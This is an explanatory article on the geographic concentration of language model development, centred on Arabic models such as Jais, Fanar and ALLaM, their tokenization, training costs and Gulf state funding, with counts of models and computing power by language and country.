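# Geographic concentration of language model development and which languages get capable models

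## How a language model is made for a language

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on such models. A model can in principle work in any language for which its developers gather enough text, but building one takes computing power, data and specialists that few organisations have. Most of the world's languages have no large model of their own.

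More than 400 million people speak Arabic, and more than 25 countries have it as an official language, according to Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) in *Fanar 2.0*, the technical report on Qatar's national model. Yet few of those countries build large models. The best-funded ones come from three Gulf states: Jais from the United Arab Emirates, ALLaM from Saudi Arabia and Fanar from Qatar. Al-Khalifa, Durrani and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Arabic Large Language Models (ALLMs)*, blame weak infrastructure, a shortage of trained staff and little cooperation between Arab countries. How much those shortages matter depends on which parts of the work a country does itself and which it takes from an existing model.

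### Collecting text

Developers start by collecting web pages, books, news, encyclopedias and program code. Fanar's developers, at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, gathered nearly one trillion tokens, the units of text a model processes and generates, which are often pieces of words. About 410 billion were Arabic, 513 billion English and 102 billion code. They included English text because it contains general and scientific knowledge that is sparse in Arabic web text, which makes up about 0.5 per cent of the web.

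Most raw web text is unusable. The Qatari team removed duplicates and obvious junk with simple rules, then used a small statistical model of Arabic Wikipedia to score how predictable each passage was. They threw out gibberish and very simple text. A classifier that looks for educational content then removed another fifth of what remained, largely advertising and adult material. Developers also add text by machine translation from English. Al-Khalifa and colleagues think that nobody could have built Arabic models with billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) without machine translation, though translated text can carry Western cultural assumptions.

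Most of the Arabic text that collectors find is Modern Standard Arabic, a simplified descendant of the Classical Arabic of the Quran. It is the shared variety for journalism, education and formal communication in every Arab country. In daily conversation people use dialectal Arabic, which has about 30 significant varieties according to *Large Language Models and Arabic Content* (Rhel and Roussinov, 2025). Linguists call this split between a formal written language and the spoken ones diglossia, a term used in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Arabic Language and its Dialects* (Mashaabi, Al-Khalifa and Al-Khalifa, 2024).

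The split explains the shape of the data. People learn to write at school, in Modern Standard Arabic, and a publisher or newspaper that wants readers in several countries has every reason to stay with it. The dialects belong to home and street, and they have no standard spelling. Where people do write them, chiefly on social media, one word turns up in several forms, sometimes in Latin letters. The differences are large enough that speakers of distant dialects often cannot follow each other. "How are you?", said to a man, is *kayfa ḥāluka* in Modern Standard Arabic, *izzayak* in Egypt, *shlōnak* in the Gulf, *kīfak* in the Levant and *kīf dāyir* in Morocco. (The forms come from a sample conversation with the Emirati model in its technical report, *Jais 2* (2026).)

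A model trained on whatever is on the web becomes better at the language of newspapers than at the language its users speak. Developers try to correct for this. The team behind Jais 2 included material in 17 dialects, and its successor, Jais 3, announced in October 2026, can transcribe dialects from 19 Arab countries, according to *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026).

### Cutting text into tokens

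Before training, a component called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, byte pair encoding. It starts with the smallest units, such as single characters, and finds the two that most often appear next to each other in a sample of text. It merges that pair into a new unit and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, typically between 30,000 and 260,000 entries. As a result, frequent strings become single tokens, while rare ones stay split into several.

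The merges therefore depend on the sample. If it is nearly all English, most merges form English strings, and Arabic letters are rarely combined. Developers usually train the tokenizer on the same text as the model, so text in a language that is rare in the training data is also split into more, shorter tokens, as *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) points out.

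Bad tokenization affects Arabic more than most languages because Arabic packs a lot into a word. It forms words by fitting a root of consonants into a pattern, so the root *k-t-b*, for writing, gives *kataba* ("he wrote"), *kitāb* ("book") and *maktūb* ("written"). It then attaches conjunctions, tense markers and pronouns directly to these words. Alqahtani and colleagues give the example وسيعرفونها, a single word meaning "and they will recognize it". GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a tokenizer with an English vocabulary that splits the word's ten letters into eleven tokens. The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3.1 produces three. A tokenizer that follows Arabic grammar produces five, for "and", "will", "recognize", "they" and "it".

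The problem has shrunk a good deal since GPT-2. In *Morphemes Without Borders*, Alakeel, Qwaider and colleagues (2026) ran several tokenizers over almost 300,000 words of Modern Standard Arabic. GPT-4 needed 4.01 tokens per word, while GPT-4o, for which OpenAI had doubled the vocabulary to roughly 200,000 entries, needed 1.76. Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 needed about 2.1. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM needed 1.24, within the 1.22 to 1.27 range that *Beyond Fertility* (2025) reports for English. Egyptian Arabic needed slightly fewer tokens per word than Modern Standard Arabic with every tokenizer, so tokenization is probably not what makes dialects hard for models. The exact gap between Arabic and English depends on how one counts words, and *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) reports that recent models need about 2.4 tokens per Arabic word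 against 1.5 to 1.6 for English.

Splitting a sentence into more tokens means it takes more computation, fills more of the model's context window, and costs more for users who pay by the token. There is only poor evidence that it also makes models worse at Arabic. Alakeel and colleagues made up 20 roots that do not exist in Arabic and asked models to apply real patterns to them, so the models could not answer from memory. GPT-4, which split Arabic words the most, got 92 per cent right, while ALLaM, which split them the least, got 20 per cent. Alakeel and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot isolate the effect of the tokenizer, because the models also differ in size, training data and skill at following instructions. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that heavy splitting stops a model from learning how Arabic words work.

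### Pre-training, fine-tuning and testing

In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more likely. The program repeats this across the whole collection of text. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The larger version of Jais 2 has 70 billion parameters, and its developers report over 600 billion Arabic tokens plus 1.6 trillion others, so training it would take about 9 × 10²³ operations. If an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is an ordinary rate, that would take about 640,000 chip-hours, or more than three months on 256 chips.

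Extra computing power only partly makes up for missing text. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training experiments covering more than 400 languages, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. When a model ran out of text in a language and repeated it, each further pass helped less, an effect that is clear in the curves for Hindi and Swahili. This is one reason developers of Arabic models include so much English and code in their training data.

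A pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Fine-tuning teaches it to do so, first with example requests and good answers, then with pairs of better and worse answers. This takes far less data than pre-training. Fanar's developers in Qatar used between several thousand and some tens of thousands of examples for each skill they wanted to add. Good judgement about the examples is scarce at this stage. Most Arabic projects start by translating public English examples. Fanar's developers had other open models grade the English examples first, and nearly half failed when the team switched to a newer, stricter grader. The team then translated the rest and adjusted their cultural references. The developers of the first Jais model wrote some of their own question-and-answer pairs about the Emirates and the surrounding region.

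Developers test models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models, and sometimes with human testers. More than 300 people from various Arab countries tried the first version of Fanar. Many Arabic benchmarks are translated from English and few cover dialects, so a model can score well and still be weak in dialects or in text originally written in Arabic.

All of this work requires staff. The Fanar 2.0 report lists 36 contributors, though they also built speech, image and translation systems. If each were paid $50,000 a year, their salaries would total $1.8 million a year, several times the cost of renting the chips for the language model.

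### Three routes to a model

A country or company that wants a model for its language can train one from scratch, continue the pre-training of an existing model, or rely on a global model (a general model built for users worldwide).

Training from scratch gives the developer control over everything, including the vocabulary. Jais 2, for example, has a vocabulary of about 150,000 entries designed around Arabic. But the developer must also supply all the computing power for training. Abbas and colleagues estimated that training a competitive model of 27 billion parameters would take 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations, far more than they could run on their 256 H100 GPUs.

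The Qatari team instead continued the pre-training of Gemma 3, a Google model whose trained parameters anyone can download. This took about 75,000 chip-hours and used about 120 billion tokens of text by the report's headline figure, or about 166 billion by its list of training stages. The main danger is that new training overwrites old skills, so the team changed the parameters in very small steps. They trained three versions on different mixtures of text (curated, educational, and English with its Arabic translation) and averaged them, giving the curated version the most weight. Google's model already had most of the resulting Arabic ability. The added training raised its average score on a set of Arabic tests from 63.3 to 66.6 per cent, while its English score stayed at 80.

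Developers now use this route for both very large and very small models. In September 2026 Humain, a technology company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, released an Arabic model built on MiniMax-M3, from the Chinese start-up MiniMax. Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* (2026) wrongly describes it as the first large model designed specifically for Arabic; the first Jais appeared in 2023. *RightNow-Arabic-0.5B-Turbo* (2026) describes a model of half a billion parameters trained on about 20 passes through Arabic Wikipedia. At 415,000 tokens a second on eight H100s, that takes about seven hours.

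| Route | Example | Tokens in training | Operations | Chip rental at an assumed $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Jais 2, 70 billion parameters | 2.2 trillion | about 10²⁴ | about $2 million |
| Continued pre-training | Fanar, 27 billion parameters | 120–166 billion | 2–3 × 10²² | about $225,000 |
| Continued pre-training | RightNow, 0.5 billion parameters | 10.5 billion | 3 × 10¹⁹ | under $200 |
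| Global model | Gemma 3 as released | none | none | none |

The rental figures are rough and exclude staff, data and fine-tuning. The Fanar figure uses the hours its developers reported, about four times what the rule of thumb gives for the listed training stages, presumably because chips run slower than assumed and teams repeat runs. The Jais figure comes from the rule of thumb alone and may be too low by a similar factor. Even so, continuing to train a large existing model costs roughly a tenth to a hundredth as much as training from scratch.

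Longpre and colleagues compared training a model from scratch with continuing to train a multilingual one, using 2-billion-parameter models in eight languages. Continuing worked better below about 144 billion training tokens, and training from scratch worked better above about 283 billion. The crossover point between those figures depended on the language, and it rises with model size. If the trend held at Fanar's size, well beyond anything they tested, the crossover would be at roughly 0.8 to 1.5 trillion tokens, which is more text than most languages have. A better-trained starting model should raise it further.

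Speakers of a language who rely on a global model don't have to pay to train one. Global models work as well as they do partly because of cross-lingual transfer, in which skill learned in one language carries over to another. Longpre and colleagues measured this by training models on two languages in equal parts and counting the tokens each model needed to match one trained on just one of the languages. If a model needed exactly twice as many, the second language had neither helped nor hurt. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. A shared script mattered even more than a shared language family, apparently because the two languages can then share tokens. This puts Arabic at a disadvantage, since none of those three languages uses its script. Even when two languages shared a script, they interfered with each other slightly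 on average.

A global developer also needs more computing for each language it adds, because the languages share the model's limited capacity. *ATLAS* estimates that serving four times as many languages without loss of quality requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.7 times as much training text, and therefore almost four times as much computing. This estimate assumes that developers divide the text equally among the languages, which they seldom do. Only 8 per cent of the tokens Meta used to train Llama 3, for example, were in languages other than English.

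## How concentrated development is, by language and by country

Concentration can mean three things: a few languages have most of the models, a few countries develop most of them, or a few countries have most of the computing power. Writers often quote a figure for one as if it measured another.

Each can change without the others. When Humain built its Arabic model on MiniMax-M3, Arabic had one more model and so did Saudi Arabia. But a Chinese company had already done the original training, and Humain's part of the work could have run on chips anywhere. When Google releases a version of Gemma that handles more languages, dozens of languages have one more model, but the United States is the only country of development that does. When Microsoft or Alibaba opens a data centre abroad, the host country has more computing power, whether or not anyone there develops a model. (A model's country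 of development is the country of the organisation that pays for and directs the work, wherever the hardware stands.)

### Models per language

Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted the models and datasets for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main website where developers share them. They used archived copies of the site's language list from each December from 2020 to 2025. The count includes speech models and small special-purpose programs as well as large language models. At least 1,732 of the languages have a model, but English, Mandarin, French and Spanish dominate.

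Occhini and colleagues ranked the languages by number of models and fitted a power law to describe how quickly the number declines with rank. In a power law, the language at rank *k* has *C*/*k*^α models, where *C* sets the overall level and the exponent α sets the steepness of the decline. If α is 1, a pattern known as Zipf's law, the language at rank 20 has half as many models as the one at rank 10.

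The number of models per language falls with the language's rank, following a power law with an exponent α of 0.89 among the top languages and 1.69 beyond about rank 116. Doubling the rank therefore cuts the number of models by 46 per cent among the top languages and by 69 per cent further down. If the language at rank 116 had 100 models, the fitted curve would predict nearly 900 for the language at rank 10 and two for the one at rank 1,160. If the gentler slope continued, the language at rank 1,160 would have 13. English has about ten times as many models as the curve predicts.

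Maithili, spoken in India and Nepal, ranks 116th. Nearly all the languages above it are official languages of a state or an international body, and schools, publishers and civil servants use them in writing. Occhini and colleagues therefore interpret the bend at rank 116 as the line between languages with institutional support and those without it. That seems plausible, though 116 is only the point where two fitted lines cross, and there is no abrupt change there.

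The Gini coefficient, better known from studies of income, measures how unevenly models are distributed across languages. It is 0 if every language has the same number of models and close to 1 if a single language has them all. It equals the average absolute difference in the number of models between two languages picked at random (allowing the same one twice), divided by twice the mean number per language.

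In an example with five languages, English has 16 models of its own, French has 3, Swahili has 1, and Wolof and Quechua have none. Two multilingual models are also listed for all five languages, which brings the counts to 18, 5, 3, 2 and 2. The average difference is 5.6 and the mean is 6, so the Gini coefficient is 5.6/12, or 0.47. Without the multilingual models, the differences stay the same but the mean drops to 4, which raises the coefficient to 0.70.

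Occhini and colleagues got a Gini coefficient of 0.910 across languages when they counted all models and datasets, and 0.966 when they counted only those that list a single language. The difference comes from the counting rule, not from a change over time. It means that many smaller languages depend on multilingual models, which may have seen very little text in any one of those languages.

A high count doesn't guarantee good models either. Occhini and colleagues stress that a listing on Hugging Face shows that somebody directed effort at a language, but the resulting model may not work well, or at all. As a check, they looked for benchmarks by taking 7,417 papers whose titles suggested a dataset or benchmark from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, and searching them for the names of all 6,003 languages. The chance that a language has even one benchmark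 falls below half at about rank 196. They discarded ambiguous matches (Afar is also a people and a region), so they will have missed some benchmarks. But the languages with many models are broadly the ones with benchmarks too, so the concentration is unlikely to be just a quirk of Hugging Face. A benchmark only makes it possible to test models in a language, and the models may still fail.

It is harder to tell whether the concentration is growing. Occhini and colleagues believe that the gaps are widening exponentially. English gained up to 50,000 models in a single year, while languages near the bottom, such as Wolaytta in Ethiopia and Kwangali in Namibia, gained about four a year on average. That gap is enormous in absolute terms, but the Gini coefficient depends on relative growth. A language that goes from two models to six has tripled its count, and if every language did the same, the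 coefficient would not change. Many of the 50,000 English models are also presumably small variations on existing ones.

The year-by-year comparison with Zipf's law doesn't show whether languages have become more or less equal, because a poor fit is compatible with either. The typical distance between the real counts and Zipf's line, on a logarithmic scale, grew from 0.42 in 2020 to 1.13 in 2023, then shrank to 0.67 in 2024. For datasets it shrank to 0.13. The better-supported conclusion is that the ranking of languages has been stable while the total has grown very fast, and that English has increased its lead over the other large languages.

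*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (2020), by Joshi, Santy and colleagues, classified languages by their resources before the current generation of chatbots. Occhini and colleagues say that research from that period mainly considered language resources, research coverage and numbers of speakers. They add measures of income, schooling and internet access.

Language coverage looks much less lopsided when one counts speakers instead of models. Occhini and colleagues also added up the speakers of every language handled by at least one of eight well-known conversational systems, including GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-R1. Between 2020 and 2024 this total rose faster, and with less of a slow start, than the use of mobile phones or personal computers did when they were first spreading. This was possible because developers can train one model on hundreds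 of languages together. The measure is generous, though, because a language counts as covered if a single model handles it, however badly, and a person who speaks two covered languages counts twice.

The number of models a country develops has little to do with whether the languages spoken there have one, and this is clearest in rich countries. According to Occhini and colleagues, 14 per cent of the languages of the United States have at least one model, compared with 14.7 per cent in Nigeria and 6.8 per cent in Australia. California, where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have their headquarters, has more languages without a model than any other US state.

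### Models per country

American organisations produced 50 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese organisations produced 30, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Together they accounted for about five in six of the 95 notable models listed that year. South Korea produced five, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom produced one each. The counts come from the research group Epoch AI, whose database covers all kinds of AI. Its staff choose models by hand that advanced the state of the art, have historical significance or attract many citations.

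A few companies account for much of the national totals. OpenAI released 19 of the models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. South Korea ranks third almost entirely because of LG AI Research, which released four. Below the top two countries, the totals are so small that one company's release schedule can move a country several places.

Stanford HAI credits a model to a country if at least one author of the paper that introduced it works at an institution there, so a model with authors in two countries can count twice. The published chart shows only selected places, so the absence of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates doesn't prove that they had no notable models.

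Epoch AI also publishes a count of every known model that took more than 10²³ operations to train, which avoids judging which models are notable. Up to about September 2025, developers in the United States had built more than half of these models and developers in China a quarter, and China's share has been growing. The European Union had 45 and the United Kingdom 42. Epoch AI assigns each model to the country where its developer is headquartered and puts cross-border collaborations in a separate category.

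A threshold of 10²³ operations is no longer very high, since renting the chips for that much training costs roughly $200,000. The larger Jais 2 model is well above it. Whether Fanar qualifies depends on whether one counts the computation Google used to train Gemma 3. The training that the Qatari team added falls short by itself, but the two together would probably meet the threshold. As more developers continue training other developers' models, this ambiguity will affect a growing share of the count.

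Counting models gives a small model the same weight as the most expensive one. The commentator Dror Poleg instead added up the estimated training compute of the notable models in Epoch AI's database, with data to August 2026, and divided a model's compute equally between countries when it had developers in more than one. The United States and China account for nearly all of that compute. The estimates are rough because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their models or training data, but the errors would have to be huge for any third country to have a substantial share.

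Research and smaller software projects are spread more widely than the training of the largest models, which is still concentrated in two countries. Taking part in AI development has become much easier in most of the world. Stanford HAI found that China leads in the number of AI papers and in citations, and that it produced 41 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. On the code-sharing site GitHub, the American share of AI projects with at least ten "stars" from other users fell from nearly 80 per cent in 2011 to 32 per cent in 2025, when Europe had 24 per cent, China 11 and India 5. The Chinese figure is certainly too low, since many Chinese developers use other sites.

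The public also tends to see national rankings without the definitions behind them. The Saudi Gazette reported that Saudi Arabia ranked third in language model development in Stanford's 2025 index, behind the United States and China. In the 2026 edition's chart of notable models, South Korea is third and Saudi Arabia does not appear. Both rankings may be right, because they cover different years and probably use different measures.

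### Computing power per country

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) was the first attempt to map where developers can rent AI chips. In October 2023, the researchers checked the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. These companies group their data centres into "regions", each near a particular city, and customers choose which region to run their work in. For each region, the researchers recorded whether it offered any of Nvidia's main AI chips, chiefly the V100 (2017), the A100 (2020) and the H100, then the newest.

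They found 187 regions in 39 countries (counting Hong Kong separately from mainland China). Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered the chips. Lehdonvirta and colleagues then sorted the world's countries into three groups:

- **Compute North:** countries with A100s or H100s, which are suited to training models. The group consists of the United States, China and 15 others, including Japan, France, India and the United Kingdom.
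- **Compute South:** 13 countries with nothing newer than the V100, which is slow for training but adequate for running a finished model. Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Saudi Arabia are among them.
- **Compute Desert:** all remaining countries, where none of the six companies offered such chips.

Which country leads depends on the chip. China had 27 regions with AI chips of any kind and the United States had 22, but the United States had 18 regions with the A100 to China's 9. Only nine regions in the world offered the H100, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. American export controls explain why China had no regions with the H100, but they don't explain why most other countries also had only old chips.

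Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten people from cloud companies, research and policy. Several explained the location of chips by the difference between training models and using them. A developer in Chile or Thailand can send a training job to a data centre in the United States with little disadvantage, so the cloud companies put their best chips in a few very large sites. Someone talking to a voice assistant notices a delay if the server is on another continent, so the companies place older chips closer to users. If this is right, the concentration of the best chips may last, because each new developer who trains in the United States makes it less worthwhile to build a training centre elsewhere. But it also means that a country can develop models without having the chips itself.

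Lehdonvirta and colleagues acknowledge that the census has a serious limitation. It counts regions, so a region with a few dozen chips counts the same as one with tens of thousands. The cloud companies keep the actual quantities secret. Interviewees generally thought that American regions had more chips of any given type. If they are right, concentration is greater than the count suggests. The census also leaves out Google's own AI chips, government supercomputers and clusters that companies build for themselves.

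Those omissions matter a great deal in the Gulf. In October 2023, the Emirates had three cloud regions, Qatar two and Bahrain one, all without AI chips, which put three of the richest Arab countries in the Compute Desert. Saudi Arabia had one region with V100s, and no other Arab country had a cloud region. Yet the first Jais model appeared that year, and Qatar's Fanar team later worked with 256 H100s. Lehdonvirta and colleagues wrote that rich countries in the Desert might use their wealth to build government-owned capacity. For Sudan or Yemen, the lack of a cloud region is much better evidence that there is little hardware to train on.

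The census is also three years old, and the number of chips has grown rapidly since. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity was equivalent to 17.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, having grown about 3.3-fold a year, or roughly elevenfold in two years. The 256 chips in Qatar would be about 1/67,000 of that capacity.

The number of countries with such chips seems to have changed far less. A later census found 132 cloud regions with AI chips in 33 countries, according to the blog Daily Planet. That census included chips other than Nvidia's, which may explain some of the increase from 101 regions. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, gives a similar figure of 32 countries with data centres fit for advanced AI development, and more than 150 with none. It also says that American and Chinese companies run over 90 per cent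 of the data centres that other organisations use for AI, which makes ownership more concentrated than location.

Counting data centres gives another result. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China. Germany is very unlikely to have more AI computing power than China. The count doesn't reflect the size of the buildings, and it includes the many that only store files or run websites.

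### Who leads in Arabic

The best-known ranking of countries by Arabic language model development puts Saudi Arabia first. It comes from a study by the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) and the King Salman Global Academy for Arabic Language, which the press covered in January 2026 in reports such as UNA's *Saudi Arabia tops the list of countries developing Arabic language models* (2026). The study identified more than 53 Arabic models, 81 per cent of them text-only, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Saudi Arabia tops countries developing Arabic language models in 2025*. Although the headlines refer to 2025, the study counted models only through the first quarter of that year.

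SDAIA is a Saudi state agency charged with making the Kingdom a world leader in data and AI, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Saudi Arabia Leads The Development Of Arabic Language AI Models*. It was therefore in effect assessing its own performance. The ranking may still be right, since Saudi Arabia has a large population by Gulf standards, many universities and a government that spends heavily on AI. But neither MEA Tech Watch nor MENA Startup Digest gives a number for Saudi Arabia or any other country, so it is impossible to tell whether the lead is large or only one or two models.

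The total also depends on what counts as a model. Jais 2 comes in more than one size, so it could count as one model or several. A student's fine-tuned version of Llama could count as much as ALLaM, or not at all. A list of large models trained from scratch would be very short, and the Emirates might well come first on it. A list of everything on Hugging Face with an Arabic label would mostly reflect who uploads many variations.

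Counts of research papers provide a check on the Saudi ranking from a source with less at stake. Arabov (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Arabic Natural Language Processing Research*, gathered 7,120 papers on the computer processing of Arabic published between 1960 and 2026, about 82 per cent of them after 2020. He extracted the countries where the authors worked and counted each country once per paper. Saudi Arabia came first with 519 papers, followed by the United States with 463 and Egypt with 266. King Saud University in Riyadh had 142 and Cairo University had 67.

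Saudi Arabia also leads in papers about Arabic, followed by Egypt and the United States, where Arabic is a minority language. The Emirates and Qatar are not in the top three, although they have two of the three best-funded Arabic models. Egypt and the United States have many researchers who can write papers about Arabic, but training a large model takes money and chips in one place.

Arabov warns that only 2,568 of the papers, or 36 per cent, had any information about the authors' country. The other 4,552 could easily change the order at the top. Saudi Arabia leads the United States by 56 papers, so the two would swap places if those 4,552 included 57 more American papers than Saudi ones, a difference of just over 1 per cent of them. Arabov adds that the gaps may cause institutions in developing countries to be undercounted, and that older papers and those in regional journals often lack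 the data. Egypt's count is therefore more likely to be too low than America's.

The table sets the rankings side by side.

| What is counted | First | Second | Third | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2025 | United States, 50 | China, 30 | South Korea, 5 | Stanford HAI |
| Cloud regions with AI chips, 2023 | China, 27 | United States, 22 | Singapore, 5 | Lehdonvirta and colleagues |
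| Cloud regions with A100 chips, 2023 | United States, 18 | China, 9 | Japan, 3 | Lehdonvirta and colleagues |
| Cloud regions with H100 chips, 2023 | United States, 8 | Netherlands, 1 | none | Lehdonvirta and colleagues |
| Data centres of all kinds, 2025 | United States, 5,427 | Germany, 529 | United Kingdom, 523 | Stanford HAI |
| Arabic models, to early 2025 | Saudi Arabia, no number given | not given | not given | MEA Tech Watch |
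| Papers on Arabic language processing, 1960–2026 | Saudi Arabia, 519 | United States, 463 | Egypt, 266 | Arabov |

The Arabic rows treat Arabic as a single language, which hides a further concentration among its varieties. Occhini and colleagues list Moroccan Arabic separately and find that it has little digital presence, although more than 90 per cent of Morocco's roughly 40 million people speak it. They suspect developers prefer Modern Standard Arabic because they expect it to be useful in more places. Arabov searched the titles and abstracts of the papers in his study for 11 varieties of Arabic and seven common tasks. The largest gaps included summarising text in the Moroccan, Iraqi and Sudanese dialects, and recognising when a text is in Sudanese or Yemeni Arabic. Some of these gaps may be smaller than they look, because a keyword search misses papers that deal with a dialect without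 naming it in the title or abstract.

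## Funding for Arabic models: the Gulf states and the rest of the Arab world

Arabic language models began in universities. In 2020, Wissam Antoun, Fady Baly and Hazem Hajj of the American University of Beirut released AraBERT, a model with about 136 million parameters that many other researchers later used to process Arabic text. The largest model in the Jais 3 series, released in Abu Dhabi in October 2026, has 375 billion parameters. Like most other large Arabic models, it depends on money from a Gulf state.

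### Small models on donated chips

AraBERT follows the design of BERT, a model Google published in 2018. It is trained to predict hidden words in a passage from the words on both sides. This makes it good at sorting texts by topic or mood, picking out names, and finding the passage that answers a question. It cannot hold a conversation because it is not trained to continue a text.

Training AraBERT took four days on a single Google device for neural networks. At the list price then, about $4.50 an hour, that would have cost around $430, but Google gave the Beirut group free use of the device under a programme for researchers. At full speed, the device could have done at most 6 × 10¹⁹ operations in four days. Training the larger Jais 2 model took about 15,000 times as many. The teams have grown too, from AraBERT's three authors to the 60 listed on *Jais-2-8B-Chat*, Inception42's download page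 for the smaller Jais 2 model.

The Beirut group went on to build AraGPT2, which generates text and has up to 1.5 billion parameters. By then OpenAI had shown with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, that much larger models could do tasks they hadn't been specifically trained for. Donated chips were no longer enough to train models of that size. Darwish (2025), in *Why We Need Arabic Language Models*, writes that training a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion words takes more than 220 H100 chips for over a month. That is about 160,000 chip-hours, or nearly $500,000 at $3 per chip-hour, which he says is often more than research institutions in the Arab world can afford.

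Darwish is a consultant to the Fanar team in Qatar and wants governments to provide steady funding, so he has an interest in the estimate. His figure is somewhat high. The usual rule of thumb gives only about 30,000 chip-hours for a trillion tokens, but a trillion Arabic words is more than a trillion tokens, and real training runs, including Fanar's, take longer than the rule implies. By either estimate, training one model would cost hundreds of times what AraBERT would have cost, and the model may turn out badly.

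The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government, was the first Gulf institution to fund a large Arabic model. In 2022 it announced Noor, which has 10 billion parameters. Jais followed a year later and had far more influence because anyone could download it.

### The Emirates

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), Inception and Cerebras Systems built Jais. The Abu Dhabi government founded MBZUAI in 2019. Inception, now called Inception42, belongs to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group chaired by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. Cerebras is a Californian company that makes AI chips.

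The first Jais had 13 billion parameters. The partners trained it from scratch on 395 billion tokens, according to MBZUAI's *Meet “Jais”, The World’s Most Advanced Arabic Large Language Model* (2023). By the rule of thumb, that took about 3 × 10²² operations, roughly what the Qatari team later used to adapt Google's Gemma 3. Jais's first adopters were mostly government bodies or companies close to the government, including the foreign ministry, the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company and Etihad Airways. The download page, Inception, MBZUAI and Cerebras' *Jais 13B*, lists an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. Abu Dhabi was therefore paying for a model that earns no licence fees. A private company would find that hard to justify, but it is much easier for a state that wants influence, local expertise and software for its ministries.

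Jais was trained on Condor Galaxy 1, a computer in Santa Clara, California, although MBZUAI's announcement describes the model as "homegrown" in Abu Dhabi. Cerebras designed and built the computer for G42 and ran it, and Cerebras engineers also worked on the model.

*Jais 2* describes Condor Galaxy 1 as a cluster of 64 Cerebras CS-2 computers. Each CS-2 has one processor made from a whole silicon wafer, which other chip makers would cut into dozens of chips. On an ordinary cluster, a large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers have to divide it among many and keep the parts synchronized. Condor Galaxy keeps the parameters in a separate memory unit. The network sends them one layer at a time to every CS-2, and each CS-2 applies the layer to different text and calculates how the parameters should change. The network then adds up the results, and the memory unit updates the parameters.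 The Jais team found that 64 CS-2s did the work almost 64 times as fast as one.

This arrangement suited a team that had money but few engineers with experience of giant clusters. It also tied the programme to one supplier, Cerebras. Cerebras was just as dependent on G42, which accounted for 83 per cent of its revenue in 2023, according to Cerebras's 2024 filing for a planned stock-market listing.

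Reuters put the price of Condor Galaxy 1 at about $100 million when G42 and Cerebras announced it in July 2023. They also used the machine for other work, so that price is not the budget of Jais. Renting enough H100s to repeat the first Jais would now cost about $65,000 by the rule of thumb, or perhaps $250,000 if the chips ran as slowly as Qatar's did. A well-off university could pay that, but it would get a 2023-level model, and Abu Dhabi has spent more on each generation since.

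The *Jais Family Model Card* describes the partners' next series, which has 20 models in eight sizes, from 590 million to 70 billion parameters. The partners trained some from scratch and adapted others from Meta's Llama 2.

For Jais 2, which MBZUAI (2025) announced that December, the developers went back to training from scratch, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. They used Condor Galaxy 1 and its twin, Condor Galaxy 2, both in California. Only a final round of reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes the better ones more likely, ran on Nvidia chips. Natalia Vassilieva, a Cerebras vice-president, said at the launch that the team had needed only a fraction of the computing power used for earlier models of similar size.

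The larger Jais 2 model was trained on about 31 tokens of text per parameter. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or more than 200 per parameter, which took about seven times as much computation as training the Jais model.

The team also avoided expensive mistakes by running small experiments first. For the original Jais, according to Vassilieva, the researchers used many small training runs to predict how a big model would turn out (Aletihad, 2026). For Jais 2, they chose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, on a model of only 100 million parameters. They used a method that keeps the best settings nearly the same as a model gets wider. To choose the mixture of Arabic, English, mathematics and code, they ran 56 studies on models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, then tried the two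 best mixtures at 6.7 billion.

An experiment at 2.7 billion parameters, with 20 tokens per parameter, takes about a thousandth as many operations as the final run. Even if all 56 experiments had been that large, they would have added only about 5 per cent to the computing bill. A programme with enough money for one large training run can therefore do a lot to make sure it works, provided it has staff who know which small experiments to trust.

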